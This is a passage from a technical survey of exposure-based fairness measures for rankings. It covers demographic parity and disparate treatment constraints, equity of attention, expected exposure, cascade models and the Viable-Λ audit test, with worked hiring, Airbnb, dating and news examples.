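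The second step is to turn the table into lists. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any table with these row and column sums is a weighted average of ordinary orders. Using whole orders avoids putting the same applicant in two places, which could happen if each rank were filled by a separate random draw. One way to find the orders is to pick one in which every item has a probability above zero at its rank, and give it a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities. That weight is then subtracted from the cells the order uses, and the process repeats until every cell is zero. A table for N items never needs more than (N−1)² + 1 orders, which is 26 for six applicants.

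Finally, the ranker draws one of these orders at random, using the weights as probabilities, and shows it to the user. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

### The six applicants

In the earlier example of six applicants for a software job, sorting by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. Singh and Joachims print slightly lower relevances for this example, but the quality scores they report fit relevances of 0.82 down to 0.77 and natural logarithms, so the calculations below use the values that fit. The exposures here use base-2 logarithms. Changing the base changes the quality scores but not the ratios between exposures.

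Under parity, one of the best policies is to toss a coin to decide whether a man or a woman ranks first, then alternate between the sexes down the list. Within each sex, the applicants stay in order of relevance.

| Applicants | Ranks 1 and 2 | Ranks 3 and 4 | Ranks 5 and 6 | Exposure of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best man, best woman | 50% at each rank | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Second man, second woman | 0 | 50% at each rank | 0 | 0.47 |
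| Third man, third woman | 0 | 0 | 50% at each rank | 0.37 |

Both groups now have an average exposure of 0.55. The quality score, discounted cumulative gain, falls from 3.8193 to 3.8031, a loss of 0.4%. This loss is a poor guide to how much parity usually lowers quality, because the six applicants are almost interchangeable. Even a random order would score 3.7903 on average, only 0.8% below the sorted order.

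The coin toss also leaves large differences within each group. The most relevant man gets 2.2 times as much exposure as the third most relevant, though their relevance differs by only 0.02. If a small advantage in relevance doesn't justify a large advantage in exposure between men and women, it is hard to see why it would justify one between two men. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that their group constraints permit such gaps.

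### When relevance really differs

They also point out a more serious problem, which is that the parity constraint takes no account of relevance. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men's stayed at about 0.8, the same coin toss would still be an optimal policy under parity. Every other place would go to a woman whom almost no employer wants, and the quality score would fall from 2.53 for the sorted order to 1.99, a loss of 21%.

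The loss can be larger if the less relevant group is also the larger one. Suppose a list has three relevant items from one group and 97 irrelevant items from another. Sorting by relevance gives the three relevant items an average exposure of 0.71. Parity cuts this to 0.21, the average for the whole list, and makes the list 71% less useful. As the irrelevant group grows without limit, the list's usefulness approaches zero.

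How damaging this is to parity depends on how far one trusts the relevance figures. Zehlike and colleagues connect the constraint with the worldview "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not differ in true merit and that any measured gap comes from bias or unequal circumstances. The opposing view, "what you see is what you get", treats the measurements as accurate. A gap of 0.03 could easily come from prejudice among a few employers, and parity then corrects an error with almost no loss. Prejudice is less likely to explain a gap between 0.81 and 0.02, so justifying parity there would require strong evidence that the measurements were wrong.

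### Tying exposure to relevance

For cases in which relevance should count, Singh and Joachims offer two other constraints, with names from discrimination law. The disparate treatment constraint requires each group's exposure to be proportional to its average relevance, U(G):

Exposure(G₀)/U(G₀) = Exposure(G₁)/U(G₁).

Dividing the left side by the right gives the disparate treatment ratio, which is 1 when the constraint holds. In the sorted list of six, the men have 1.82 times the women's exposure but 1.04 times their relevance, so the ratio is 1.7483. A ranking that meets the constraint would still give the men 4% more exposure than the women.

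The disparate impact constraint considers clicks instead of visibility. It assumes that the chance of a click on an item is its exposure multiplied by its relevance. If CTR(G) is the average of these products for a group, the constraint is

CTR(G₀)/U(G₀) = CTR(G₁)/U(G₁).

The corresponding ratio for the sorted list is 1.82. The table shows how the three constraints affect the six applicants when the ranker chooses between the same two alternating orders.

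| Constraint | Chance of the order with men first in each pair | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sorted by relevance) | – | 0.710 | 0.391 | 3.8193 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 0.551 | 0.551 | 3.8031 |
| Disparate treatment | 57% | 0.561 | 0.540 | 3.8044 |
| Disparate impact | 50% | 0.551 | 0.551 | 3.8031 |

Disparate impact gives almost the same result as parity because relevance appears in both the numerator and the denominator of CTR(G)/U(G). This ratio is the average of the members' exposures, weighted by relevance. If everyone in a group is equally relevant, relevance cancels out and only average exposure remains. The constraint differs from parity when relevance varies within a group, because exposure for an irrelevant member counts for little or nothing.

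Neither constraint is representational parity in the sense of a target share that is independent of merit. Under disparate treatment, a group's target is its share of the total relevance, so a group with low relevance scores has a low exposure target, even if prejudice caused the low scores. If 3% of employers are biased against women, the men's extra 4% of exposure in the example reproduces that bias. Disparate impact constrains expected clicks, and a group could be highly visible without meeting that constraint.

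The legal names are also disputed. As Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, US law lets people challenge a practice for disparate impact if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Zehlike and colleagues call the "disparate impact" label misleading here because they take the legal test to be a departure from statistical parity, which ignores relevance. They treat the click constraint as another version of disparate treatment. That fits the constraint's use of relevance scores, but in the six-applicant example it behaves much more like parity.

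Ekstrand and colleagues use more neutral names, exposed utility ratio for the first and realized utility ratio for the second. They also point out that the first compares a group's total exposure with its total relevance, so a ranker can satisfy it by showing the wrong members of the group. If one woman is highly relevant and another is not, exposure for either counts equally towards the women's total. Singh and Joachims's method guards against this only because it also searches for the most useful policy.

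The disparate treatment constraint can also be impossible to satisfy. In the example where the women have very low relevance, the men are 40.5 times as relevant on average, but even sorting by relevance gives them only 1.82 times the exposure. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group, so that the less relevant group can move further down. Because logarithmic weights fall slowly, this example would need more than 10¹⁷ extra items between the men and the women.

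The same difficulty affects the "CEO" image search described earlier, one of the cases that motivated the constraint. If pictures of men have relevance 0.7, pictures of women have relevance 0.3, and there are equally many of each, disparate treatment requires men to have 70% of the exposure. Under logarithmic weights, putting every man above every woman gives men at most 65%, however long the list is. By this measure, a list with no women on its first page gives women too much exposure. This strange result comes from the weight that the logarithmic curve gives to low ranks, and it disappears if ranks beyond the first page are given zero weight.

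Singh and Joachims also tried the three constraints on 25 news articles from two sources, using readers' ratings as relevance. Sorting by relevance put the second source's first article at rank 5, and the parity constraint moved it to rank 1 or 2. The sorted order already came close to satisfying the disparate treatment constraint, so adding it hardly changed the quality score. The disparate impact constraint reduced quality more than disparate treatment did, but less than parity.

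### What a single user sees

All these constraints apply to averages over a policy, so an individual list can be far from equal. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which a ranker uses a coin toss to decide whether to show a recruiter ten candidates from one group or ten from the other. Each group gets five of the ten places on average, and if the groups are the same size, their average exposure is also equal, but every recruiter sees candidates from only one group.

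The linear program is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, because it maximizes usefulness. For the 25 news articles, the best policy under parity was almost a fixed order, with some variation at the beginning. Exposure can be more unequal in short lists. When the six applicants alternate, the group that comes second in each pair gets 25% less exposure in that list. Some of this gap is avoidable, because the same table of probabilities also splits into the order man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the same order with men and women swapped. In either of these, the worse-off group gets only 15% less. Both pairs of orders have the same average exposure and the same quality score, so the linear program doesn't distinguish between them.

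How much equality within each list matters depends on why parity is wanted. If an applicant appears in hundreds of searches by different recruiters, average exposure is a reasonable measure of opportunity. It is much less useful for someone applying to a single recruiter, especially if the ranker bases the order on the recruiter's identity, so that the recruiter always sees the same order. Ekstrand and colleagues accept averages only where the total benefit over time is what matters, and they give lists of job candidates as a case where every list may need to be fair.

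They similarly doubt that fair image search results on one occasion make up for unfair results on another. If the concern is that pictures mislead the viewer, a page of only male chief executives misleads whoever sees it, even if someone else sees a page of women.

*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) notes that the law may require every list to be fair to groups in settings such as online recruiting. But the paper also gives a reason to randomize the order, which is that any fixed order denies an opportunity to one of two equally relevant people. Its goal is therefore to find policies that vary the order while keeping every list within limits for each group.

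*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) describes an algorithm that draws a ranking at random from those that meet set limits for each group. The user chooses the minimum and maximum number of places each group can have in the top k. The algorithm can work from an order of candidates, without relevance scores. The limits rule out a coin toss that gives a group either all ten places or none, but they are counts, so two groups with equal numbers in a list can still have unequal exposure.

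### Recent uses of the exposure gap

Singh and Joachims's method adjusts a ranking after a model has estimated relevance, and it needs each item's group label to do so. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, build the constraint into training instead. They penalise the model for the squared difference between the groups' average exposures, so that the trained model can rank items without group labels. They count only exposure in the first K places, arguing that people who allocate interviews or disaster relief often ignore everything below a cut-off.

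However, they calculate an item's exposure by applying the exponential function to its score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all the items, instead of using a position weight. Exposure therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, so two models that put the items in the same order can have different exposure gaps.

Other researchers use the exposure gap to detect bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes a study, with Georg Ahnert and Claudia Wagner, of algorithms that build rankings from people's pairwise judgments. One test used 4,806 photographs of faces, with equal numbers of men and women at each age. Crowdworkers had judged which of two people was older. They tended to see women as younger than men of the same age, and three algorithms that ignored gender placed too many men at the top. Because the men and women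 had the same distribution of true ages, the exposure gap was evidence of bias in the judgments.

A ranking can have no exposure gap and still be inaccurate. The researchers also simulated 400 people in two groups with the same distribution of skill, and judges who were biased against one group. EPIRA, a re-ranking method that swaps people until the exposure gap is small enough, largely removed the gap but did not make the ranking reflect skill more accurately. FA\*IR reduced both the gap and the overall error.

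In another simulation, the disadvantaged group took part in more comparisons than the other. The RankCentrality algorithm then closed the exposure gap for a time, but did so by placing members of that group at both ends of the ranking. The few at the top received enough exposure to offset the many at the bottom, as with the one man placed above four women in the survey's example.

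## Attention in proportion to relevance, over many rankings (2018–2020)

Equal average exposure lets a few group members at the top of a ranking offset many at the bottom. *Equity of Attention*, which appeared in the same year as Singh and Joachims's constraints, rules this out by comparing individuals. It requires every ranked person or item to receive attention in proportion to relevance, so that for any two of them

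a₁/r₁ = a₂/r₂,

where a is attention and r is relevance. The principle comes from research on equity in economics and psychology, which holds that people's rewards should be proportional to their contributions. The attention values are fixed position weights, not observations of users, so in the terms used earlier they measure exposure.

A single list almost never meets this requirement, because attention usually falls much faster from rank to rank than relevance does. The paper's main example is 1,728 Airbnb listings in Geneva, with guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. Under geometric weights with a stopping probability of 0.5, cut off after rank 5, the top listing gets 52% of the attention. The ratings are fairly close together, so each listing deserves roughly an equal share, which would be 0.06%.

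The ranker can make up for this by changing the order from one search to the next. The amortised version of the definition therefore compares totals over a sequence of rankings. Let A(i) be the attention that item i has received so far and R(i) the relevance it has accumulated. The sequence is fair if A(i)/R(i) is the same for every item. Attention and relevance each add up to 1 in every ranking, so this means that A(i) must equal R(i). The unfairness score is the sum of the gaps:

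Unfairness = Σ |A(i) − R(i)|, summed over all items i.

Suppose two equally relevant items compete for two places. Each deserves half of the attention, but under logarithmic weights first place gets 61% and second place 39%. After one search, the unfairness is 0.113 + 0.113, or about 0.23. If the items swap places for the next search, each has received a total attention of 1.00 and the unfairness returns to 0. If they never swap, the unfairness grows by about 0.23 with every search and reaches about 23 after 100.

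When relevance is split less evenly, the more relevant item should be first more often. An item with 60% of the relevance should be first in 94% of searches. An item with 70% can't get a proportional share of attention, because even being first in every search would give it only 61%.

Raj and Ekstrand call the score "inequity of amortised attention" (IAA), and researchers still use it, though not always in its original form. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) rescales exposure and relevance to run from 0 to 1, then averages the gaps. If the rescaling sets the lowest observed value to 0 and the highest to 1, it can change the result considerably. Among the six job applicants, relevances of 0.82 and 0.77 would become 1 and 0, so the last applicant would deserve the minimum exposure instead of nearly as much as the first. *Offline Evaluation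 Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds at least one flaw in every existing measure that compares individual items' exposure with their relevance. The flaws concern how the measures are computed, how they can be interpreted or what they can express.

### Re-ordering one search at a time

Singh and Joachims's linear program chooses probabilities for a single query. *Equity of Attention* instead chooses one definite order for each search as it arrives, without knowing which searches will follow. For every item i and rank j, the algorithm calculates the gap that would remain if the item went there:

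|A(i) + w(j) − (R(i) + r(i))|,

where w(j) is the weight of the rank, r(i) is the item's relevance to the current search, and the totals cover all earlier searches. It then picks the order with the smallest sum of gaps, provided that the quality of the top k results is at least θ times that of the sorted order. The problem is an integer program because each item must go wholly to one rank.

The setting θ limits how much ranking quality can drop. At θ = 1, the algorithm can only reorder tied items. At θ = 0, it can use any order, including one that puts an irrelevant item first because that item is owed attention.

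The number of item–rank pairs grows with the square of the list's length, and the largest lists in the experiments had thousands of items. The researchers therefore re-ranked only 100 candidates per search. They included the k most relevant items so that some order would always meet the quality limit. The remaining candidates were the items with the largest attention deficits.

The simplest experiment used 100 equally relevant people and gave all the attention to first place, as in an app like Uber that shows one match by default. Each person then needs to be first once in every 100 searches. The unfairness score rises to 50 after 50 searches and falls back to 0 after 100, whereas a fixed order would score 198 after 100. When relevance fell linearly down the list, no two people were equally relevant, so any gain in fairness lowered quality. When relevance fell exponentially, the sorted order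 stayed the same even if the ranking had to keep only half of its original quality.

The Airbnb experiments covered Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. One version repeated the same search 20,000 times. Without a quality limit, unfairness in Boston came close to 0 about once every 3,944 searches, the number of listings in the city. Under some stricter limits, unfairness eventually began to grow steadily, because no listing with a large deficit was relevant enough to take first place. Another version cycled through seven ratings, such as cleanliness and location. Even θ = 1 worked very well in this version, because many listings tied for the top rating and different listings did well on different criteria.

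The Airbnb data suit the method because guests give mostly high ratings, so many listings are nearly equal and can be rotated. The experiments also show that fairness can take a long time to achieve, since a Boston listing might wait thousands of searches for its turn. Balancing attention took longer in a further test on about 20,000 queries from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, because each author appeared in few rankings. Such delays may be too long for a job applicant who is on the market for a month.

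### What a group receives

If every individual's attention is proportional to their relevance, every group's is too, because a group's totals are the sums of its members' totals. Raj and Ekstrand's group version compares these sums, so a group that contributes 10% of the relevance should get about 10% of the exposure.

Equity of attention thus gives a group attention in proportion to its total relevance, not its size. If women are half of the candidates but have 40% of the total relevance, they should get 40% of the attention, and giving them half would be unfair to the men. Like Singh and Joachims's disparate treatment constraint, equity of attention is therefore not a form of representational parity.

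*Equity of Attention* allows an exception. The people running a ranking may prefer equal attention for everyone when they suspect that the ranking is biased but can't correct it, or when the list has no query, as with election candidates on an information site. They can get this by setting all the relevances to the same value. Each group's share of attention then equals its share of the candidates, which is representational parity. *Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) makes this choice explicit with a "merit" value for each item. Setting merit equal to relevance gives what the paper calls meritocratic fairness, and setting it to 1 for every item gives demographic fairness.

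Fairness to individuals guarantees fairness to groups, but not the reverse. Suppose two women have 40% and 10% of the relevance and two men have 25% each, while the four ranks bring 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the attention. A ranker could always put the less relevant woman first and the more relevant one last, with the men alternating between second and third. Each group then has 50% of the relevance and gets 50% of the attention, so the group score is a perfect 0. The individual score is 0.6 per search, because the more relevant woman gets a quarter of her proportionate share of attention and the other woman gets four times hers.

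*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) had already raised this problem for statistical parity in yes/no decisions. An organisation that knows little about a group's culture may meet its target but select the wrong members because it looks for the wrong signs of talent. A hostile organisation may choose unqualified members on purpose, to build a case against selecting the group in future.

Even a score computed over individuals can hide harm to one of them, because it sums everyone's gaps. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, use the largest individual gap instead. They prove that the largest group gap can't exceed the largest individual gap when a group's attention and relevance are averages over its members. The proof also covers some measures that compare whole distributions of attention and relevance.

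This guarantee caps unfairness between groups, but reducing unfairness between individuals can still widen the gaps between groups. On 6,197 doctors' profiles from the review site RateMDs, re-ranking to minimise the sum of the gaps cut the largest individual gap by 28% but widened the largest group gap by 8%. Re-ranking to minimise the largest individual gap cut that gap by 70% and the largest group gap by 62%. On one synthetic dataset, the group results were reversed. Minimising the sum narrowed the largest group gap by 39%, and minimising the largest individual gap widened it by 36%.

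### Attention from the wrong searches

Adding up attention across different queries creates another problem, because some attention is unwelcome. Balagopalan and colleagues give the example of a female doctor who appears near the top only for searches such as "rude" and "bad dentist". Her total attention can still match that of male doctors who are equally relevant to those searches but get their attention from favourable ones.

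To fix this, they multiply both attention and relevance by the query's polarity, which is positive for a favourable search and negative for an unfavourable one. Suppose two equally relevant doctors, a man and a woman, appear in two favourable searches and two unfavourable ones, and first place gets all the attention. If the man is first in both favourable searches and the woman in both unfavourable ones, each has 2 units of attention and 2 of relevance, so the ordinary unfairness score is 0. With polarities of 1 and −1, the man's attention becomes 2 and the woman's −2, while the relevance of each becomes 0, so the unfairness is 4. It would be 0 if each doctor came first in one favourable search and one unfavourable one.

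On real and synthetic data, rankings often looked fairer under measures that ignored polarity than under measures that included it, especially in comparisons between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues see this as a more general form of De Jonge and Hiemstra's 2023 finding that someone could manipulate search results without an amortised measure detecting it.

### Expected exposure

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020), Diaz, Mitra and colleagues measure fairness separately for each query, so unfairness in one query cannot be offset by another. Like Singh and Joachims, they evaluate a ranking policy by the average exposure it gives each item, which they call expected exposure. They hold that items with the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure.

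The target comes from an ideal policy, which ranks all relevant items above all irrelevant ones and orders the items within each set uniformly at random. If judges used more than two grades, the policy sorts items by grade and shuffles them within each grade.

Let c be the probability that a user continues from one rank to the next, so that rank k has a weight of c^(k−1). These are the geometric weights again, scaled so that first place is worth 1. If a query has m relevant items, the ideal policy gives each of them the average weight of the first m ranks:

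ε* = (1 − c^m) / (m(1 − c)).

With c = 0.5 and two relevant items, each should receive (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The loss for a policy is the squared distance between the exposure ε(i) that each item gets and its target ε*(i). Multiplying out the square splits the loss into three parts:

Σ (ε(i) − ε*(i))² = Σ ε(i)² − 2 Σ ε(i)·ε*(i) + Σ ε*(i)².

The term Σ ε(i)² measures disparity and is large when exposure is concentrated on a few items. The term 2 Σ ε(i)·ε*(i) measures relevance and is large when exposure goes to the items that should have it. The remaining term is the same for every policy. The table gives rounded values for a list with two relevant and two irrelevant items, where this constant term is 1.20.

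| Policy | Disparity term | Relevance term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: shuffle within each grade | 1.20 | 2.39 | 0 |
| Fixed order, relevant items first | 1.33 | 2.39 | 0.13 |
| Shuffle the whole list | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| Fixed order, relevant items last | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.40 |

The relevance term is the same for the ideal policy and for a fixed order that puts the relevant items first, even though the fixed order always ranks the same relevant item at the top. The disparity term differs between those two, but it is the same for the best and worst fixed orders because it doesn't depend on which items are relevant.

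The ideal policy depends heavily on how finely the judges grade. If they grade all six job applicants "suitable", the ideal policy shuffles the whole list and the women get half of the exposure. If the grades are the original scores, from 0.82 to 0.77, no two applicants tie and the ideal policy is the sorted order, which gives the women 36% under logarithmic weights. Equity of attention would give them 49% with the same scores, because it depends on the size of the differences in relevance as well as their order. Diaz and colleagues warn that their target will under-expose a group whose items tend to have lower grades, and suggest a different target where that is a concern.

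Their experiments tested whether the measure could distinguish good randomisation from bad. They randomised 440 sets of search results from a 2004 evaluation in two ways. One drew items for each rank with probabilities based on their scores, so high-scoring items usually stayed near the top. The other swapped random pairs regardless of score. At every level of disparity, the score-based method kept more relevance. A standard quality score for the original fixed rankings could not show this difference. The relevance term alone added little, since its correlation with that score was 0.99.

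Researchers have since adapted the framework. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) also treats each query independently and assumes that users repeat it many times. That assumption is less realistic for rare searches. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) applies expected exposure to recommender systems, with a separate policy for each user.

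### The disparity term as a parity measure

Diaz and colleagues also define a group version, which adds up the exposure of each group's items before squaring. If the total exposure is fixed, the disparity term is smallest when every group has the same exposure. With two groups and a total of 1, the term is 0.50 for an even split, 0.52 for 60/40 and 0.82 for 90/10. Used alone, it therefore measures representational parity, with equal exposure for every group as the target. Raj and Ekstrand classify it as a measure of statistical parity.

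This target differs from that of Singh and Joachims, who equalise the average exposure per member. On a list of 90 men and 10 women, their constraint gives the women 10% of the exposure, while the disparity term is lowest when the women get 50%. Diaz and colleagues allow other targets, such as each group's share of the population, but those require the full squared distance from the target.

They tested the group version by training neural networks on a collection of 10,000 web search queries. In place of demographic groups, they used three bands of PageRank, a score for web pages based on the links to them. They scored each network by the area under its trade-off curve between relevance and disparity. Training for ordinary relevance gave an area of at most 0.112. Training for equal expected exposure between items raised it to 0.141, and training for equal exposure between bands raised it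 to 0.178. Training for fairness between equally relevant items therefore helped groups, but less than training for group parity directly. Bands of web pages may not behave like groups of people, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about hiring.

### The cascade model

The weights so far depend only on rank, but in the cascade model they also depend on what the user has already seen. Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of a major search engine's results and compared four explanations of how clicks changed. The best explanation for the early ranks was that users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a worthwhile result.

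Diaz and colleagues use a version in which users may also give up. If c is again the probability of continuing and s(j) is the probability that the item at rank j satisfies the user, the exposure at rank k is

c^(k−1) · (1 − s(1)) · (1 − s(2)) · … · (1 − s(k−1)).

*Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) sets c to 0.5, and s to 0.7 for a relevant item and 0 for an irrelevant one. An item in second place then has an exposure of 0.5 if the first item is irrelevant, but only 0.15 if it is relevant. A candidate can therefore lose exposure without changing rank, because a relevant candidate has replaced an irrelevant one above it.

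This makes the disparity term harder to use as a parity measure, because total exposure is no longer fixed. Suppose one group has a single relevant item and another has a single irrelevant one. Putting the irrelevant item first gives exposures of 1 and 0.5, a 67/33 split with a disparity of 1.25. Putting the relevant item first gives exposures of 1 and 0.15. This 87/13 split is more unequal, yet the disparity falls to 1.02 because users leave sooner, which reduces total exposure. Measuring parity under the cascade model would require converting each group's exposure into a share of the total before squaring.

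In the TREC track, a shared test for search systems, participants re-ranked academic papers over sequences of 25,000 queries. Biega and colleagues grouped authors by the economic development of their countries or by how often other researchers had cited them, then compared each group's share of the total exposure with its share of the total relevance. A system that shuffled the papers at random did well on this measure but had the worst ranking quality of all. Random order gives each group exposure roughly in proportion to its number of papers. If the groups' papers are about equally relevant on average, each group's share of exposure also roughly matches its share of relevance, even though many papers at the top are irrelevant.

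## Making the verdict depend on how users look (2019)

Measures of exposure need position weights, which researchers have mostly chosen by convention. Sapiezynski and colleagues instead start with the ranking and search for an attention curve under which each group would get its target share. The ranking fails if the only curves that achieve this are ones that real users don't follow. They call this the Viable-Λ test, where Λ stands for the curve's unknown parameters. They designed it for auditors, who can often see a site's results but not its click records.

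### How the test works

The auditor first gives each result a probability of belonging to each group. A candidate whose first name is equally common among men and women would count as 0.5 towards each. By contrast, most earlier measures need a definite label for everyone. Probabilities also work with more than two groups. For a continuous trait such as political leaning, a score can replace them.

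The auditor then picks a family of attention curves. Sapiezynski and colleagues use the geometric curve, cut off at the end of the list and rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Its only parameter, λ, is the stopping probability that earlier formulas called γ. On a long list, a user with stopping probability λ looks at about 1/λ results on average. If w(k) is the weight of rank k and m(k) is the probability that the result there belongs to the group, the group's share of attention is

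E = Σ w(k) · m(k), summed over all ranks k.

The auditor compares E with a target share p, by default the group's average share of the whole list, using a distance measure and a tolerance. In the case studies on hiring and dating, the distance is the gap between E and p in standard errors, where one standard error is √(p(1−p)/n) for a list of n results. The usual tolerance is one standard error, so with 100 results and a target of 50%, a group may have between 45% and 55% of the attention.

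Suppose a recruiter's search returns 50 men and 50 women. Men fill the first ten places, and the other 40 men and the 50 women are evenly mixed below them. The women's share then depends on λ.

| λ | Women's share of attention | Shortfall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 44% | 1.2 |
| 0.037 | 38% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 6.1 |

The list is within the tolerance only if λ is below about 0.017. The auditor could check whether that is realistic by observing a few recruiters. In a hypothetical example from the paper, 16 users look at 27 results on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 21 to 33 results, so λ is between 1/33 and 1/21, or 0.030 and 0.048. (The paper misprints the upper limit as 0.47, which would include users who look at only two results.) For λ in that range, women get 34% to 40% of the attention, so the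 list fails.

Under the paper's formal definition, a list is unfair if no permitted curve brings the gap within the tolerance and if the curve that does so matches real behaviour. This is confusing because, read literally, the second condition is about a curve that the first rules out. The introduction has a clearer version, in which a list is unfair if the curve it needs does not match observations of real users. So a list is fair if at least one realistic curve gives every group its target share, within the tolerance.

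The range of permitted curves matters a lot, especially when the target is the group's share of the list. As λ approaches 0, the weights become equal, and each group's share of attention approaches its share of the list regardless of the order. Even a list with all 50 men above all 50 women would pass if λ could be as low as 0.004. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore advise auditors to narrow the range using whatever they know about users. A list counts as fair until the auditor has ruled out every curve under which it would pass, so an auditor who knows little about users will rarely be able to fail a list.

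### Why not logarithmic weights

Earlier work usually used the logarithmic curve, but Sapiezynski and colleagues leave it out of their candidates for two reasons. It gives too much weight to the bottom of long lists (the last ten of 1,000 results together weigh as much as the first). It also has no parameter to adjust, so the same curve applies to someone looking for a film trailer and an employer who reads dozens of résumés.

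Because the weights decline slowly, first place's share of attention also depends on the length of the list. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, first place gets 22% of the attention on a list of ten, 5% on a list of 100 and less than 1% on a list of 1,000, even though a user who reads only the first few results behaves the same way in all three cases. Under a geometric curve with λ = 0.3, first place gets about 30% each time.

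The argument against logarithmic weights is stronger than the argument for geometric ones. Sapiezynski and colleagues require only that the weights form a probability distribution over the list and that high ranks get much more weight than low ones. At least two other families of curves, the log-series and the truncated Pareto, also meet these requirements. The researchers call the geometric curve a reasonable starting point and say another might suit a real audit better.

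The choice of λ affects both building a fair list and testing one. If one result in ten comes from a minority group, it should get 10% of the attention. The rank that comes closest to that share is 5 when λ is 0.1 and 3 when λ is 0.5. With five results from each group and λ = 0.5, first place alone gets half of the attention. The fairest order then puts one member of group A first, all five members of group B next, and the rest of group A at the bottom. That order gives group A 51% of the attention, but only 43% if λ is really 0.1.

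### Job candidates, dating profiles and political news

Sapiezynski and colleagues tried the test on data from three services. They describe these as demonstrations rather than audits because they did not know how the services' users distribute their attention.

The hiring data came from Chen and colleagues, who had searched a résumé site for 35 job titles in 20 US cities. Of the 692 lists with any results, 412 had at least 100 candidates. The researchers estimated each candidate's gender from their first name and used each list's own gender balance as its target. About 92% of the lists passed at one standard error, and all passed at two. According to the paper's text, 6% of the lists failed because of bias against women and 3% because of bias against men, but its chart shows 5% and 3%.

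A flat enough attention curve would pass any list against this target, so the paper's description of the failing lists as biased whatever the curve can't be literally true. The 92% therefore depends on which curves the researchers allowed. Fixing the curve in advance gives a more robust result. Women were under-represented more often than men under all nine curves the researchers tried, which represented recruiters who view between 10% and 50% of the results on average.

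The tolerance is also questionable because the standard error is calculated as if all 100 people in a list of 100 counted equally, while a steep curve puts most of the weight on a few of them. If 50 men and 50 women were shuffled at random, their shares of attention at λ = 0.1 would miss the target by more than one standard error about 60% of the time. Failing at a single steep curve is therefore weak evidence of bias. Letting a list pass under any permitted curve makes the test more lenient but doesn't correct the standard error.

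For the dating study, the researchers ran the same search from one author's account every 15 minutes for a week. This produced 672 lists of 100 profiles, with 4,407 different profiles in all. They used Face++, a commercial face-analysis program, to infer race from the photographs. It classified 13% of the profiles as Black, but the average list was 16% Black. With 13% as the target, the service over-represented Black profiles.

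The service may have done this deliberately. Other research had found that Black users are at a disadvantage in online dating, and the service could have been showing them more often to compensate for fewer clicks. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore also tried using each group's share of the displayed profiles as the target. Most individual lists then passed under every curve. Among the lists that failed, more were unfair to Black users than to others if users saw only a small part of the list, but more favoured Black users if they saw between 30% and 45% of it. This happened because white profiles took first place in 54% of the lists, although they made up 48% of the profiles displayed, while Black profiles were over-represented at most of the other high ranks.

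Combining lists made them look fairer. If a Black profile came first in two of ten searches, first place in the combined list would count as 20% Black. The more lists the researchers combined, the more often the result passed, though steeper curves required more lists to pass. This approach is close to the amortised attention of *Equity of Attention*, applied to groups. The result is more reassuring than most averages over rankings because all the lists went to the same user, who would have seen the balanced mix over the week.

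The third study used websites' partisan scores instead of a protected group. Its data covered the first page of results for 1,443 web searches, and Ronald Robertson, a co-author of the paper, had already published it with other colleagues. They scored 19,022 websites based on which registered voters shared links to them on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). Wikipedia scored −0.22 and YouTube 0.13. The target was an attention-weighted average score of 0.

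Sapiezynski and colleagues picked three searches to show the effect of the curve. The results for "financial regulation" were neutral under any curve. The results for "obamacare continue" included three highly conservative sources and leaned conservative when attention was spread evenly. But three of the first four results were liberal, so the page leaned liberal under a steep curve. The results for "medicare reform" were almost all from liberal sources, but the first was strongly conservative, so the page leaned conservative under a steep curve.

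Suppose the first of ten results scores 0.9 and the other nine score −0.2. With equal attention, the average is −0.09, a slight liberal lean. If the first result gets more than about 18% of the attention and the others share the rest, the average leans conservative. The researchers chose their three searches as striking examples, so the study shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

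### What people actually look at

An auditor who wants to measure the curve instead of assuming it has two main sources, eye movements and clicks. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that eye-tracking is expensive, that companies rarely share click records, and that clicks only approximate what people see. Results from one site may also not apply to another.

Where users look and where they click can give quite different curves, even on the same page. Joachims and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 29 students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Only the first five or six results were visible without scrolling. Attention dropped after those results, stayed fairly level to rank 10, and dropped sharply again at the end of the page. A geometric curve can't reproduce this pattern because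 it falls by the same proportion at every rank.

The definition of attention matters for a list that ranks women second in every pair, as LinkedIn's counting rule allows. In the top pair, the woman gets almost as much attention as the man if attention means looking, but much less if it means clicking.

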